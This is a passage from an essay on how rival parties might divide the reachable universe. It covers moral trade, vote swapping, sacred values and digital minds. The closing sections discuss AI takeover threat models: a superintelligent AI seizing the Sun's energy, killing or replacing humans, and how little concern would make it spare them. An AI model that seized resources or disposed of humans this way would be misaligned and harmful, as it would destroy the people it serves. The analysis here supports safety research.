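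Real people may be less flexible than the agents in any of these models. Tomasik points to research on sacred values, things that people refuse to trade for money, such as holy land. Offering money for such things tends to harden the refusal. People seem more willing to give way if the other side also concedes something sacred, so a settlement between moral or religious groups may need more than a division of stars.

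### Enforcing a settlement across galaxies

S takes a risk by agreeing to the deal, because it gives up its chance of winning in return for a promise it may be unable to enforce once L controls 20 billion galaxies. L would gain almost nothing by breaking the promise, but a linear party has a use for even one more star. Tomasik warns that the race to develop AI is more like the "wild west" than a peaceful society, where contracts and courts uphold such bargains.

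Distance makes this worse. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge, transmitted as digital minds, would take 55 million years to arrive, and news of the decisions would take as long to get back. If the supercluster stayed together for 10¹² years, there would be time for about 10,000 such rounds, or fewer because space is expanding.

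Sending the messages looks feasible. By Tomasik's figures, a signal of 22 terawatts, about twice humanity's total power use in the 1970s, could be picked up 720 light years away, and the range grows with the square root of the power. Sending a signal 55 million light years directly would take nearly six billion times as much power, which is only about a three-thousandth of the Sun's output. The relay stations Tomasik suggests would reduce the power needed further.

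Checking that settlers in distant galaxies keep the agreement is harder. The congress could send inspectors, but cheaters could destroy them, and Tomasik doubts that anyone could verify afterwards what had happened. Settling every galaxy with the same mix of factions might work better, since each faction would have rivals close enough to watch it and strong enough to resist. This could also fail if one faction wiped out the others in some galaxy and nobody elsewhere noticed or could intervene.

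Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could assign each other separate regions, or agree on a single payload for every probe, which would keep any faction from settling more than its share. Either way, the settlers' goals would have to stay the same for billions of years while the settlers learn and change. Settlers in galaxies that don't communicate may develop different values and eventually come into conflict.

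Bargaining would be much easier within the Milky Way than across the supercluster, since a round of talks would take about 100,000 years. The supercluster has perhaps a thousand times as many stars, but Tomasik doesn't think that should affect the calculations much. He may be right about S, but hardly about a party that values resources linearly.

### A reserve in the Milky Way

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks what goal people should give an AI far more intelligent than they are. One option is to tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom worries that the AI might turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium if the true morality were a hedonistic theory on which the only right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone alive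 would probably die.

Bostrom suggested keeping a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", and letting the AI turn everything else into hedonium. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used for pleasure, and humans and animals could thrive in the remaining one for billions of years. By the hedonistic standard, this would be nearly as good, in fractional terms, as converting everything. Ord later put the number of reachable galaxies at about 20 billion, which makes the preserve's share five times larger than Bostrom's figure implies, but still negligible. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this outcome, and thought the preference "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

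The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to that last remark. He imagined Bostrom having to make the final choice between a universe of hedonium and one with the preserve. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which by the hedonistic standard would be far worse than any wrong ever committed on Earth. Excusing it by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom shares the intuition in favour of the preserve and denies only that choosing it gives great weight to morality.

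The objection is strong if one person controls the outcome and can choose either universe, but much weaker if the hedonists have to compete for control. If refusing the preserve makes others fight them and lowers their chance of success by even one in a billion, they lose more expected pleasure than the Milky Way could ever have held. Bostrom similarly writes in the book that if the morally best plan has no chance of being adopted, it may be morally better to promote a nearly ideal plan that does.

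Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving only Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life on Earth, and devoting the rest of the cosmos to producing as much moral value as possible. The hedonists would then give up roughly one planetary system instead of a galaxy. Haggstrom's objection would still apply, since even one star could support an immense amount of pleasure.

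Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a self-interested argument for sharing the gains from advanced AI widely. There is more than one empty galaxy for each person alive, and most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom also recommends agreeing to share early, because the eventual winner has a selfish reason to agree while nobody knows which project will reach superintelligence first. That reason weakens as superintelligence gets closer.

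Bostrom has doubts about the argument's assumption that selfish wants level off. People who want to be the richest person of all can't all be satisfied, however much there is to share. New technology may also make wealth more useful. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but a digital mind with a thousand times the computing power of another might live a thousand times longer, at least by its own experience of time. Bostrom had already raised this possibility in 2003, after remarking that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money.

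Even so, physics limits how far extra resources can prolong a single life in which each moment builds on the last. Bostrom expects most people to prefer 2,000 extra years for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000. People with such preferences would still want insurance, but their satiation point could be far above one planetary system.

### A bet on the size of the universe

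In October 2014 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on decision theory, published a LessWrong post titled *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* Dai noted that people had once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but that the best guess had since become a finite total, something like 10¹²⁰ operations.

Dai imagines two people at a time when both possibilities still seemed open. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with more than seven trillion threes. They make a bet. If the universe is the small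 one, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is the large one, Eve gives Tom $100,000.

Eve expects to gain $450,000, half of $1 million minus half of $100,000. Her own life will be much the same in either universe, so a dollar is worth about as much to her in both. Tom would spend money to raise the chance that advanced AI turns out well, and even a tiny increase in that chance is worth incomparably more if the universe is large. So he would give up almost anything in the small universe for a little more money in the large one.

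Like insurance, the bet benefits both a linear and a self-interested party. But the two have no contest to settle, and they gain because they have different views of when money matters. The bet also leaves the linear party with nothing in the universe we seem to live in, whereas Tomasik's deal leaves it with nearly everything.

Many people, unlike Tom and Eve, are drawn to both views. Bostrom and Ord had proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Dai points out that these delegates could have made the same bet with their votes. Those who care about astronomical waste would have traded away their influence in a small universe for more influence in a large one. Since the universe now looks small, the other delegates should be in charge, and the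 person should stop caring much about distant galaxies.

Dai never made such a trade and still seemed to care about those galaxies. The puzzle is whether to act as if the delegates had made the deal. Updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed some years earlier, suggests that one should. Under this theory, people follow the plan that would have looked best before they learned the facts, even if following it now brings no benefit.

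One commenter replied that a sensible parliament would let its decisions depend on what people later discover, instead of handing over power unconditionally. But the bet already does this, since its outcome depends on which universe we are in. Another suspected that the parliament was a bad model of how people think, or should think. Dai had become more sceptical of it too, but saw a similar problem for any alternative. If a person's moral theories can trade with each other, they can make the same bet. If they can't, the person will sometimes choose one option even though every theory considers another at least as good.

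A further reply questioned whether the person could keep the bargain. In a large universe, the utilitarian side could demand great sacrifices, and people who make great sacrifices for years often become less productive. If the selfish side couldn't have kept its part of the deal in the large universe, the utilitarian side owes it nothing in the small one. Dai knew of no specific argument against honouring the imagined deal, but noted that the conclusion was counterintuitive, that updateless decision theory might be wrong, and that nobody knew what the theory implied for human beings.

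The bet may also have little effect on who controls the galaxies. Eve can use all of Tom's money today, but if one planetary system would satisfy her, she would pay nothing for control of the remaining stars, and Tom would have no reason to sell them. The trade could still leave the self-interested side in charge of a person's career and savings, where most of the choices now lie. Dai returned to the subject in 2018 in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, and accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. Dai suggested that such a person could look for things to care about whose expected value may be much greater than anything our universe can provide.

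## Toby Ord's theory of moral trade, 2015

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies trades between separate people, whereas Dai's delegates trade inside one person's head. In its everyday examples, people trade changes in diet, donations and votes. People dividing galaxies would have far more at stake but would face most of the same obstacles.

Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to help people in poor countries. He eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, will give 1 per cent of her income. Neither would have made the change for the sake of the other's cause alone. Paul's new diet brings the poor several hundred dollars a year, and Victoria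 roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

Victoria also cares about poverty, though less than Paul does, so their views are fairly compatible. People with directly opposed views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity opposing a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports the bill. If the two gifts cancel out, neither achieves anything. Both of them think well of Oxfam, so they give it the combined $2,000 instead. Ord points out that Americans give hundreds of millions to billions of dollars a year to opposing causes, such as the two main political parties.

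Ord's definition of moral trade leaves out exchanges that don't depend on a difference in moral views. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign don't count, even if both think the world is better for it, because the swap depends on their different needs. Two people with the same moral code can still make a moral trade if the code tells each of them to put her own family first. Ord calls a moral trade pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed if not. Both examples are pure, although Victoria and Paul each make a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, and the stranger only wanted the money, the trade would be mixed. The Milky Way division is pure if the first group wants a good society for moral reasons, and mixed if its members only want good lives for themselves.

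### How much the donors can disagree

Rebecca and Christopher can still make a deal if they planned to give different amounts. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 each and he could send the other $9,000 to his own side.

The two donors may also each think that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then believes that the opposing $1,000 undoes only half of their own $1,000 gift, so the two gifts together have the same effect as giving $500 to their own side. If they trade, Oxfam gets $2,000 instead. Each should accept the trade if they value a dollar for Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar for their own campaign.

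That threshold rises with overconfidence, but never above one half. A donor who thinks their own side's spending is ten times as effective as the other's values the two gifts together at $900, and accepts if Oxfam is more than 45 per cent as good as their own cause. A donor who thinks the other side's spending is useless accepts if Oxfam is more than half as good. Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists could not agree once each side put its own chance of winning at 65 per cent. They had only the disputed animals to divide, whereas Rebecca and Christopher can spend their money on something they both value.

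### Deals where none seemed possible

Ord plots the parties' options on a graph, scoring them by one party's moral view on the vertical axis and by the other's on the horizontal axis. The parties will freely agree only to options above and to the right of the status quo, because with any other option at least one of them would do better by refusing. In Ord's graph, two of the four Pareto optimal options fail this test. Choosing between the other two is a problem for bargaining theory, and Ord warns that the parties could lose much of the possible gain by negotiating badly.

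Sometimes no single option is better for both people than acting separately. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a project for Sunday afternoon. They would achieve much more by working together on either one, but each would slightly rather work alone than help with the other's. With invented numbers for Ord's example, each scores 10 on their own moral view if they work separately. If they team up on Ana's project, she scores 20 and he scores 8, and if they team up on Ben's, the scores are reversed. Ben would refuse the first plan and Ana the second. If the choice came up every week, they could take turns. For a single Sunday they could toss a coin, which is worth 14 to each of them in expectation.

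They could also use side payments. Ana might move some of her charitable giving to a charity that Ben prefers. Suppose each $100 she moves lowers her score by 1 point and raises his by 2. If they work on Ana's project and she moves $400, both score 16, which beats the coin toss.

Ord concludes that side payments almost always do better than lotteries. Changing the odds of the coin moves points from Ana to Ben at a fixed rate, here one for one. Moving donations does the same at a different rate, here one for two. Donations can move in either direction, so a rate that is bad for payments from Ana to Ben is good for payments from Ben to Ana. The pair can therefore choose the project whose supporter can pay more cheaply, and lotteries do equally well only when the two rates are equal. Ord allows for an exception if the value of the payments is strongly nonlinear in their size. Tomasik's party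 with the giant brain is an example, since a small share of the matter is worth almost nothing to it.

### Who would refuse

Moral trade suits consequentialists because they judge actions by their outcomes and most don't care who brings a good outcome about. But they may also be the least reliable partners. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that keeping it would be wrong. This concern applies to the Milky Way division, which would give total utilitarians, who are consequentialists, control of nearly everything.

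Deontologists, who think some acts are duties and others forbidden whatever their results, won't agree to do anything they consider forbidden. That still leaves many trades, including all of Ord's examples. A deontological vegetarian might care much more about not eating meat herself than about what Paul eats, and so see less point in the deal. She might also think that Paul's vegetarianism has little moral worth if he only does it as part of the deal. Ord replies that anyone who objects to making animals suffer must see some value in other people stopping. Societies also routinely give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as prison for murder. Deontologists who would never break a promise are also very good people to trade with.

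Virtue ethicists care about character, and paying a friend to act compassionately isn't obviously compassionate. Ord replies that Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons, so Paul may grow more compassionate by living as a vegetarian. This seems the weakest of the three replies. Paul might equally come to see vegetarianism as a service he sells, and Ord offers no evidence about which habit would form.

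### Would you have done it anyway?

Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle, and separates two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is doing what they promised. Victoria isn't there when Paul eats lunch, and their deal may last for years. Friends may simply believe each other. Others can ask for donation receipts at the end of the tax year and stop if the other side has cheated, which gives both a reason to keep going. They can also put money in escrow, which they lose if they break the deal. Contract law works similarly, since a court doesn't force an actor to make a film but can make breaking the contract expensive.

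Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to become a vegetarian anyway, and Victoria might have been about to raise her donations. Receipts and contract law don't help here. Even Paul can't be sure what he would have done, and the longer the deal runs, the harder it is to tell. Ordinary purchases rarely raise this problem, because shops don't give their goods away. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods, such as a year, and between people who can rely on each other's honest judgement.

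The blogger Jeff Kaufman (2014) raised a problem with incentives in *Counterfactual Trust*, written after he heard Ord speak on the subject. If many people were buying promises of vegetarianism, others might start eating meat just to sell the promise to stop, which comes close to extortion. Ord accepts that this could cancel much of the gains, but argues that it couldn't make things worse overall, because people who thought it did would stop making offers. He seems to overlook that each buyer might still gain from their own offer while the offers together encouraged people to start eating meat for the money.

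In the Milky Way division, the total utilitarians might well doubt that people content with one star would ever have competed for the other galaxies. This doubt hardly matters because the total utilitarians give up so little, and a small concession requires much less counterfactual trust than a large one. AI enforcers of the kind proposed for space probes would mostly help with factual trust, which is trust that the other side will keep the agreement.

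### Swapped votes and cancelled donations

Legislators have long traded votes, and in 2000 American voters began to do so online. Many people who preferred the Green candidate Ralph Nader for president would have chosen the Democrat Al Gore over the Republican George W. Bush. Websites paired Nader supporters in close states with Gore supporters in states where the result was certain, and each promised to vote for the other's candidate. This gave Gore a vote where it could affect the result and kept Nader's national total the same, which mattered because he needed 5 per cent of the national vote to qualify his party for federal funding. Another site, VotePair, did the same in 2004.

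California's Secretary of State threatened to prosecute the operators of two vote-swapping sites, voteswap2000.com and votexchange2000.com. The operators shut the sites down and sued. In 2007 the federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that the First Amendment protects such swaps. *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the ruling at length. The judges held that a vote swap is not vote buying, since a swapper gets only a slightly better chance of the result they want. The state had also raised the danger of fraud, a failure of factual trust. Users could lie about where they lived, trade the same vote several times, or promise a vote they didn't intend to cast. The court found no evidence that anyone had done so in the sites' short life, and noted that a cheat would have had to exchange emails with each victim. In *Porter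 v. Jones* (2008), the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Kleinfeld dissented, arguing that swapping amounts to buying votes.

Repledge, a company that Eric Zolt founded with two colleagues, tried to apply the idea behind Rebecca and Christopher's trade to campaign donations. Supporters of opposing candidates would pledge money, and the site would send matching amounts to charity instead. Before the 2012 election, Repledge asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether this was legal. A draft in the FEC's *AO 2012-08* (2012) concluded that it was not, because corporations may not help people contribute to candidates. The FEC's *Certification* (2012) records that two draft opinions each failed 3–3, with the three commissioners who supported one opposing the other.

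The law firm Covington, in *The FEC Where a Tie Can Be Almost a Win* (2014), advises all but the most cautious clients to treat a tied vote as permission, because the FEC would also need four votes to pursue them. Repledge's site came down anyway, before it had cancelled any donations.

In November 2015, a month after Ord's paper was published, the FEC approved a new version of Repledge's plan for the 2016 presidential race. The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) gives an example in which members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other. Charities get $1,400, the first candidate gets the remaining $300, and the second gets nothing. Repledge would run drives of one or two weeks and charge a fee of about 1 per cent.

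Ord suggests a more flexible market in which donors also name a rate, for instance by offering to cancel each dollar of their own against 80 cents pledged to the other side. A computer could match the offers as a stock exchange does. This would allow for charities that differ in effectiveness and donors who disagree about it, though Ord would start with one-for-one matching.

Neither version solves the problem of counterfactual trust. Someone who was always going to give $100 to Oxfam could pledge it to a candidate instead. If the site matched the pledge, Oxfam would get the money anyway and the opposing candidate would lose $100.

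No market for cancelling out opposing donations seems to have become established since, although people keep proposing them. The reading list on the *Moral trade* page of the EA Forum, a site for people interested in doing good effectively, includes Eric Neyman's 2020 post on moving money from politics to charity and Pete Rowlett's 2024 post on developing counterfactual trust. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) argues that in well-structured trades Democrats and Republicans, or campaigners for and against abortion, could both gain by their own moral standards.

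### When an offer of money hardens refusal

Some people react to an offer of trade with anger. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked members of student political groups about routine purchases, such as food and cleaning, and about things that Americans can't legally buy, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the forbidden purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68, though libertarians reported little outrage at either.

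In another experiment, 228 people judged a hospital director who had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy and spending it on other things the hospital needed. They were angriest when he chose the hospital after long thought. Even when he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he had found the decision difficult. When he had one liver and two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. It seemed wrong to them even to weigh a life against money, but not to weigh one life against another. These experiments measured outrage at other people's trades, not whether anyone refused a deal of their own.

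Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, came closer to that. They described hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They randomly split each group into thirds. One third read about a deal that required a painful concession, another read the same deal with an added benefit, usually money, and the rest read it with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. Each group took part in two such experiments, and this paragraph covers three of the six.

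| Group | Basic deal | With money | With a symbolic sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
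| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Everyone opposed the concessions, but some said they would never accept them, however great the benefit to their people. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees. Offering money made them angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, but softened the others. The symbolic sacrifice instead cut the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust by about half, and the odds that an absolutist settler would express intense support for violence by three quarters. It did not make people think that peace was more likely to work, so it seems to have mattered to them for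 its own sake.

The effect also appears outside ancient religious disputes. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. In the part about nuclear energy, 14 per cent said that Iran should not give up its programme whatever the benefits. Adding $40 billion to a deal, or threatening sanctions, lowered this group's approval and made them expect more anger among Iranians. The effect on approval was small and only just statistically significant. A separate survey about nuclear weapons found no such backlash, but the difference between the two surveys was not statistically significant.

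All these deals were hypothetical, and the absolutists in Iran were a small minority, but the results fit Tomasik's warning that a settlement between moral or religious groups may need more than dividing up the stars. Victoria and Paul's bargain seems closer to the symbolic deals than the paid ones, since each does something for the other's cause. Ord suggests that a special currency, good only for buying moral services, might make people less uncomfortable about mixing money with sacred values.

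### People outside the deal

A trade can please both parties and still harm other people. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives the example of a state where 49 per cent support Bush, 48 per cent Gore and 3 per cent Nader. Bush would win there, but if all the Nader supporters swap votes with Gore supporters in other states, Gore wins. Bush's supporters lose, though they had no part in the trade. The court saw nothing improper in that, since 51 per cent of the state preferred Gore to Bush.

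Ord compares such effects to pollution from ordinary trade, and expects the benefits to outsiders to outweigh the harm as long as people of all moral views take part. For example, many outsiders would be glad that Oxfam got the gun lobbies' money. One way to limit the harm would be to let people trade only for an end to conduct that they think is wrong and the other party considers morally neutral. Nobody would then be paid to abandon a cause, but livestock farmers would still lose customers through trades like Victoria's.

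A trade could also be bad by the correct moral view, if there is one. This can't happen if one of the parties holds that view and is right about the facts, because that party would only agree to a trade that was better by its own standards. When neither party meets these conditions, Ord thinks trades that improve the world by the parties' own views will still usually improve it by the correct view, because people's moral views probably cluster around the correct one. He adds that if our views were too wrong for this to hold, moral education and strength of will would also be making things worse.

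Ord's argument is more convincing for diets and donations than for galaxies. People who broadly agree about how to treat their neighbours can disagree completely about whether to fill a galaxy with hedonium, with human families or with nothing. Two parties who were both slightly wrong about what makes a life good could repeat the mistake across 20 billion galaxies. Ord also relies on people being able to stop making offers that turn out badly, but they may have only one chance to divide the universe.

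## Sharing with digital minds and AI systems that want more, 2018 to 2026

In the examples so far, the parties who wanted every galaxy were people. Advanced AI could add digital minds, which run on computers instead of brains, and AI systems with aims nobody intended. Most humans would then be the satiable side of the bargain. They might also be the weaker side, in which case the others would need a reason to share.

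### A thousand times as much to divide

In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler made an early argument for sharing: if wealth grows enough, a safe share of it is worth more to each rival than an attempt to take nearly everything. Drexler pictured AI as a set of services that people use to automate research and production, and the rivals dividing the proceeds were still human ones, such as states and billionaires.

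Suppose two rivals each hold 0.5 units of resources and value resources logarithmically. If the total grows by 50 per cent, a rival who seizes 90 per cent of it has 1.35 units and leaves the other with 0.15, far less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, a rival who seizes 90 per cent still leaves the other with 100 units, or 200 times its starting amount. The winner also gains little from the seizure. An even split multiplies its holdings by 1,000 and the seizure by 1,800, which is only 8.5 per cent better on a logarithmic scale.

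Seizing 90 per cent also provokes resistance. Suppose a rival that tries and fails keeps what it had at the start. After thousandfold growth, trying is better than accepting an agreed half only if the chance of success is more than 92 per cent. After growth of 50 per cent, a 41 per cent chance would be enough.

In a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adds that the logarithmic model probably understates the case. The model treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal in value to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but someone who now lives on $100,000 would care much more about the first. People who care about their rank could also keep it, since billionaires could stay at the top and build starships while the poorest owned orbital spacecraft. But growth does little to satisfy people who want power over others.

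The argument works only if the rivals treat the expansion as a single choice. Thousandfold growth equals about 17 rounds of 50 per cent growth, and rivals who fought over each round separately would have a stronger motive to grab resources every time. Drexler therefore wanted governments and other institutions to have draft agreements ready before the growth became obvious.

Peaceful sharing also depends on the parties having wants that level off. A party that values resources linearly values 900 units 1.8 times as much as 500, so it would try to seize 90 per cent of the total rather than accept half if its chance of success were above about 56 per cent, however much the total had grown. Some of the parties that advanced AI could create might value resources this way.

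### Minds that get more from each star

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They call such minds super-beneficiaries. Philosophers know them as "utility monsters", Robert Nozick's name for creatures that gain so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to give them everything.

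A digital mind could need far fewer resources than a human to stay alive. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, so one could live through thousands of years in a calendar year. Anyone with the hardware could also copy them in moments.

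Digital minds might also feel better than we do. Boredom and tolerance wear down most human pleasures, and a designed mind could do without both. Its best moments might also be more intense than any of ours. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our greatest pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make a mind's greatest pleasures as strong as its worst pains.

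Some philosophers think that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. On this view, a shortcut to creating wellbeing is to build minds with easily satisfied desires, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Each of these minds would be as satiable as anyone could be, but the population as a whole wouldn't be, because someone could always build more of them and a total utilitarian would see value in each one.

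Applying ordinary political principles to digital minds would put humans at risk. If a state paid everyone a basic income and counted digital minds as people, their numbers could grow until an equal payment was too small to keep a human alive. If each resident had one vote, digital minds would soon control the taxes and the property laws. Some philosophers see this as a reason never to create such minds, especially if morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating new happy people. Shulman and Bostrom reply that few people would accept the strict form of this view of morality, since it would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

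They then compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that for ordinary humans it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because total wealth would be so many times larger than today's.

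If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, 0.01 per cent of them is two million, so anyone who wants a common-sense utopia would get essentially everything they want. The figure of 90 per cent slightly overstates what people with logarithmic wants would get. They would get 82 per cent of their maximum if resources are counted in stars, and 89 per cent if the unit is humanity's present power use. Counting in stars, they would need about 0.6 per cent of the total to reach 90 per cent. That would still leave the total utilitarians more than 99 per cent, so the compromise doesn't depend on the exact split.

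### A deal that holds afterwards

The third policy appeals to both sides before super-beneficiaries exist, because nobody yet knows which side will end up in control or which moral view is right. Each side can give up its chance of getting everything in return for a much better chance of a good outcome. Shulman and Bostrom think the deal would be harder to keep once the digital minds exist. Humans would then be a tiny minority living beside faster and more capable minds, and a simple utilitarian would want to take back even humans' 0.01 per cent.

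Their main practical proposal is to create a large majority of digital minds that live very well, want to preserve the arrangement, and design later generations to want the same. This majority would replace the balance of power that protects parties in an ordinary bargain.

Shulman and Bostrom propose judging whether rules are fair to digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would probably limit births or require parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves, a person and all their copies might have to share one vote. Similar limits on digital minds therefore needn't be discriminatory. Protecting a minority that is expensive to support wouldn't be strange either, since societies already do this for elderly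 people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Designing digital minds to consent is more troubling. Many people would object to parents who edited their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child has a natural default that parents can leave alone, while programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. Built-in obedience might also conflict with the rest of a child's character and make the child suffer, while careful designers could avoid such a conflict in a digital mind.

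The second answer is better. The first explains why designers must choose something, but not why they may choose what suits them. The proposal also assumes that designers can reliably give minds the preferences they intend and keep those preferences stable over many generations. If they can't, humans may face an AI that never agreed to any compromise and wants as many resources as it can get.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

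Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) disputes the claim, made by some enthusiasts for fast AI progress, that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a hole for sunlight to reach Earth, which receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare that much, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

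An AI might leave humans their sunlight because they can trade something for it, because the AI cares about them a little, or because sparing them insures the AI against some other loss. The size of the universe strengthens each of these reasons by making the sunlight a smaller share of the resources the AI could have, but it isn't a reason to share in itself.

People who expect payment to work often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they trade, Freedonia needs only 25 hours for the same meals and Sylvania needs 45.

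This shows that trading is better for both countries than working alone, but not that it is better for Freedonia than taking Sylvania's land. A superintelligent AI would gain from buying human work only if humans could make more of what it wants with Earth's sunlight than it could itself. Cars could do more than horses with the same resources, and the horse population fell sharply after cars arrived.

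An AI could also be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely to last, because a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel would consider that a failure and build a more ambitious AI. An AI may have a hundred different wants, and if even one of them can never be fully satisfied, the AI will want all of the Sun's energy. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it.

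Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), makes a similar case about an AI that is indifferent to humans. It could use both the Sun and Earth's plants and animals, and would use anything that yielded more energy than it took to collect. Humans could also build a rival superintelligence. An AI able to rearrange atoms at will could turn its human trading partners into better ones.

The danger of a second superintelligence seems the weakest of these points when the AI is already very powerful. One commenter on the post replied that guarding every human with several superintelligences would not take many more resources than feeding the humans. But the rest of the argument is sound for a linear AI with no concern for humans. If it owns everything and humans have nothing it lacks, it will not give them even a trillionth of its resources.

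### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Soares's post that the important question is how much an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since an AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human environment, and keeping it liveable might slow the AI by about a month. A later LessWrong post, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources.

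Ord's figures roughly agree. If each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion of the total.

Very little concern for humans would therefore be enough for an AI to spare them. Suppose it values an outcome at the fraction of the reachable universe it uses for its own aims, plus a bonus *w* if humanity survives and lives well. If sparing humanity takes up a fraction *c* of the reachable universe, the AI spares it whenever *w* is larger than *c*. By these estimates, a *w* of one billionth would probably be enough. Christiano points out that humanity spends much more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many things people care about only slightly, including the welfare of fictional characters and respect for gods they don't believe in.

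An AI with many different wants is more likely to have one that never levels off, as Yudkowsky says, but it is also more likely to have one that favours the survival of the civilisation that built it. Such an AI could take nearly everything because of the first want and still leave humans a planet because of the second.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as making it share human values. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But it might then replace humans with an improved version, much as people who love nature might preserve a forest but remove the animal suffering from it. The ecologists and animal welfarists in Tomasik's bargain treated wild animals this way, and the animals had no say. An AI that preserved humans could likewise disagree with them about what was worth preserving.

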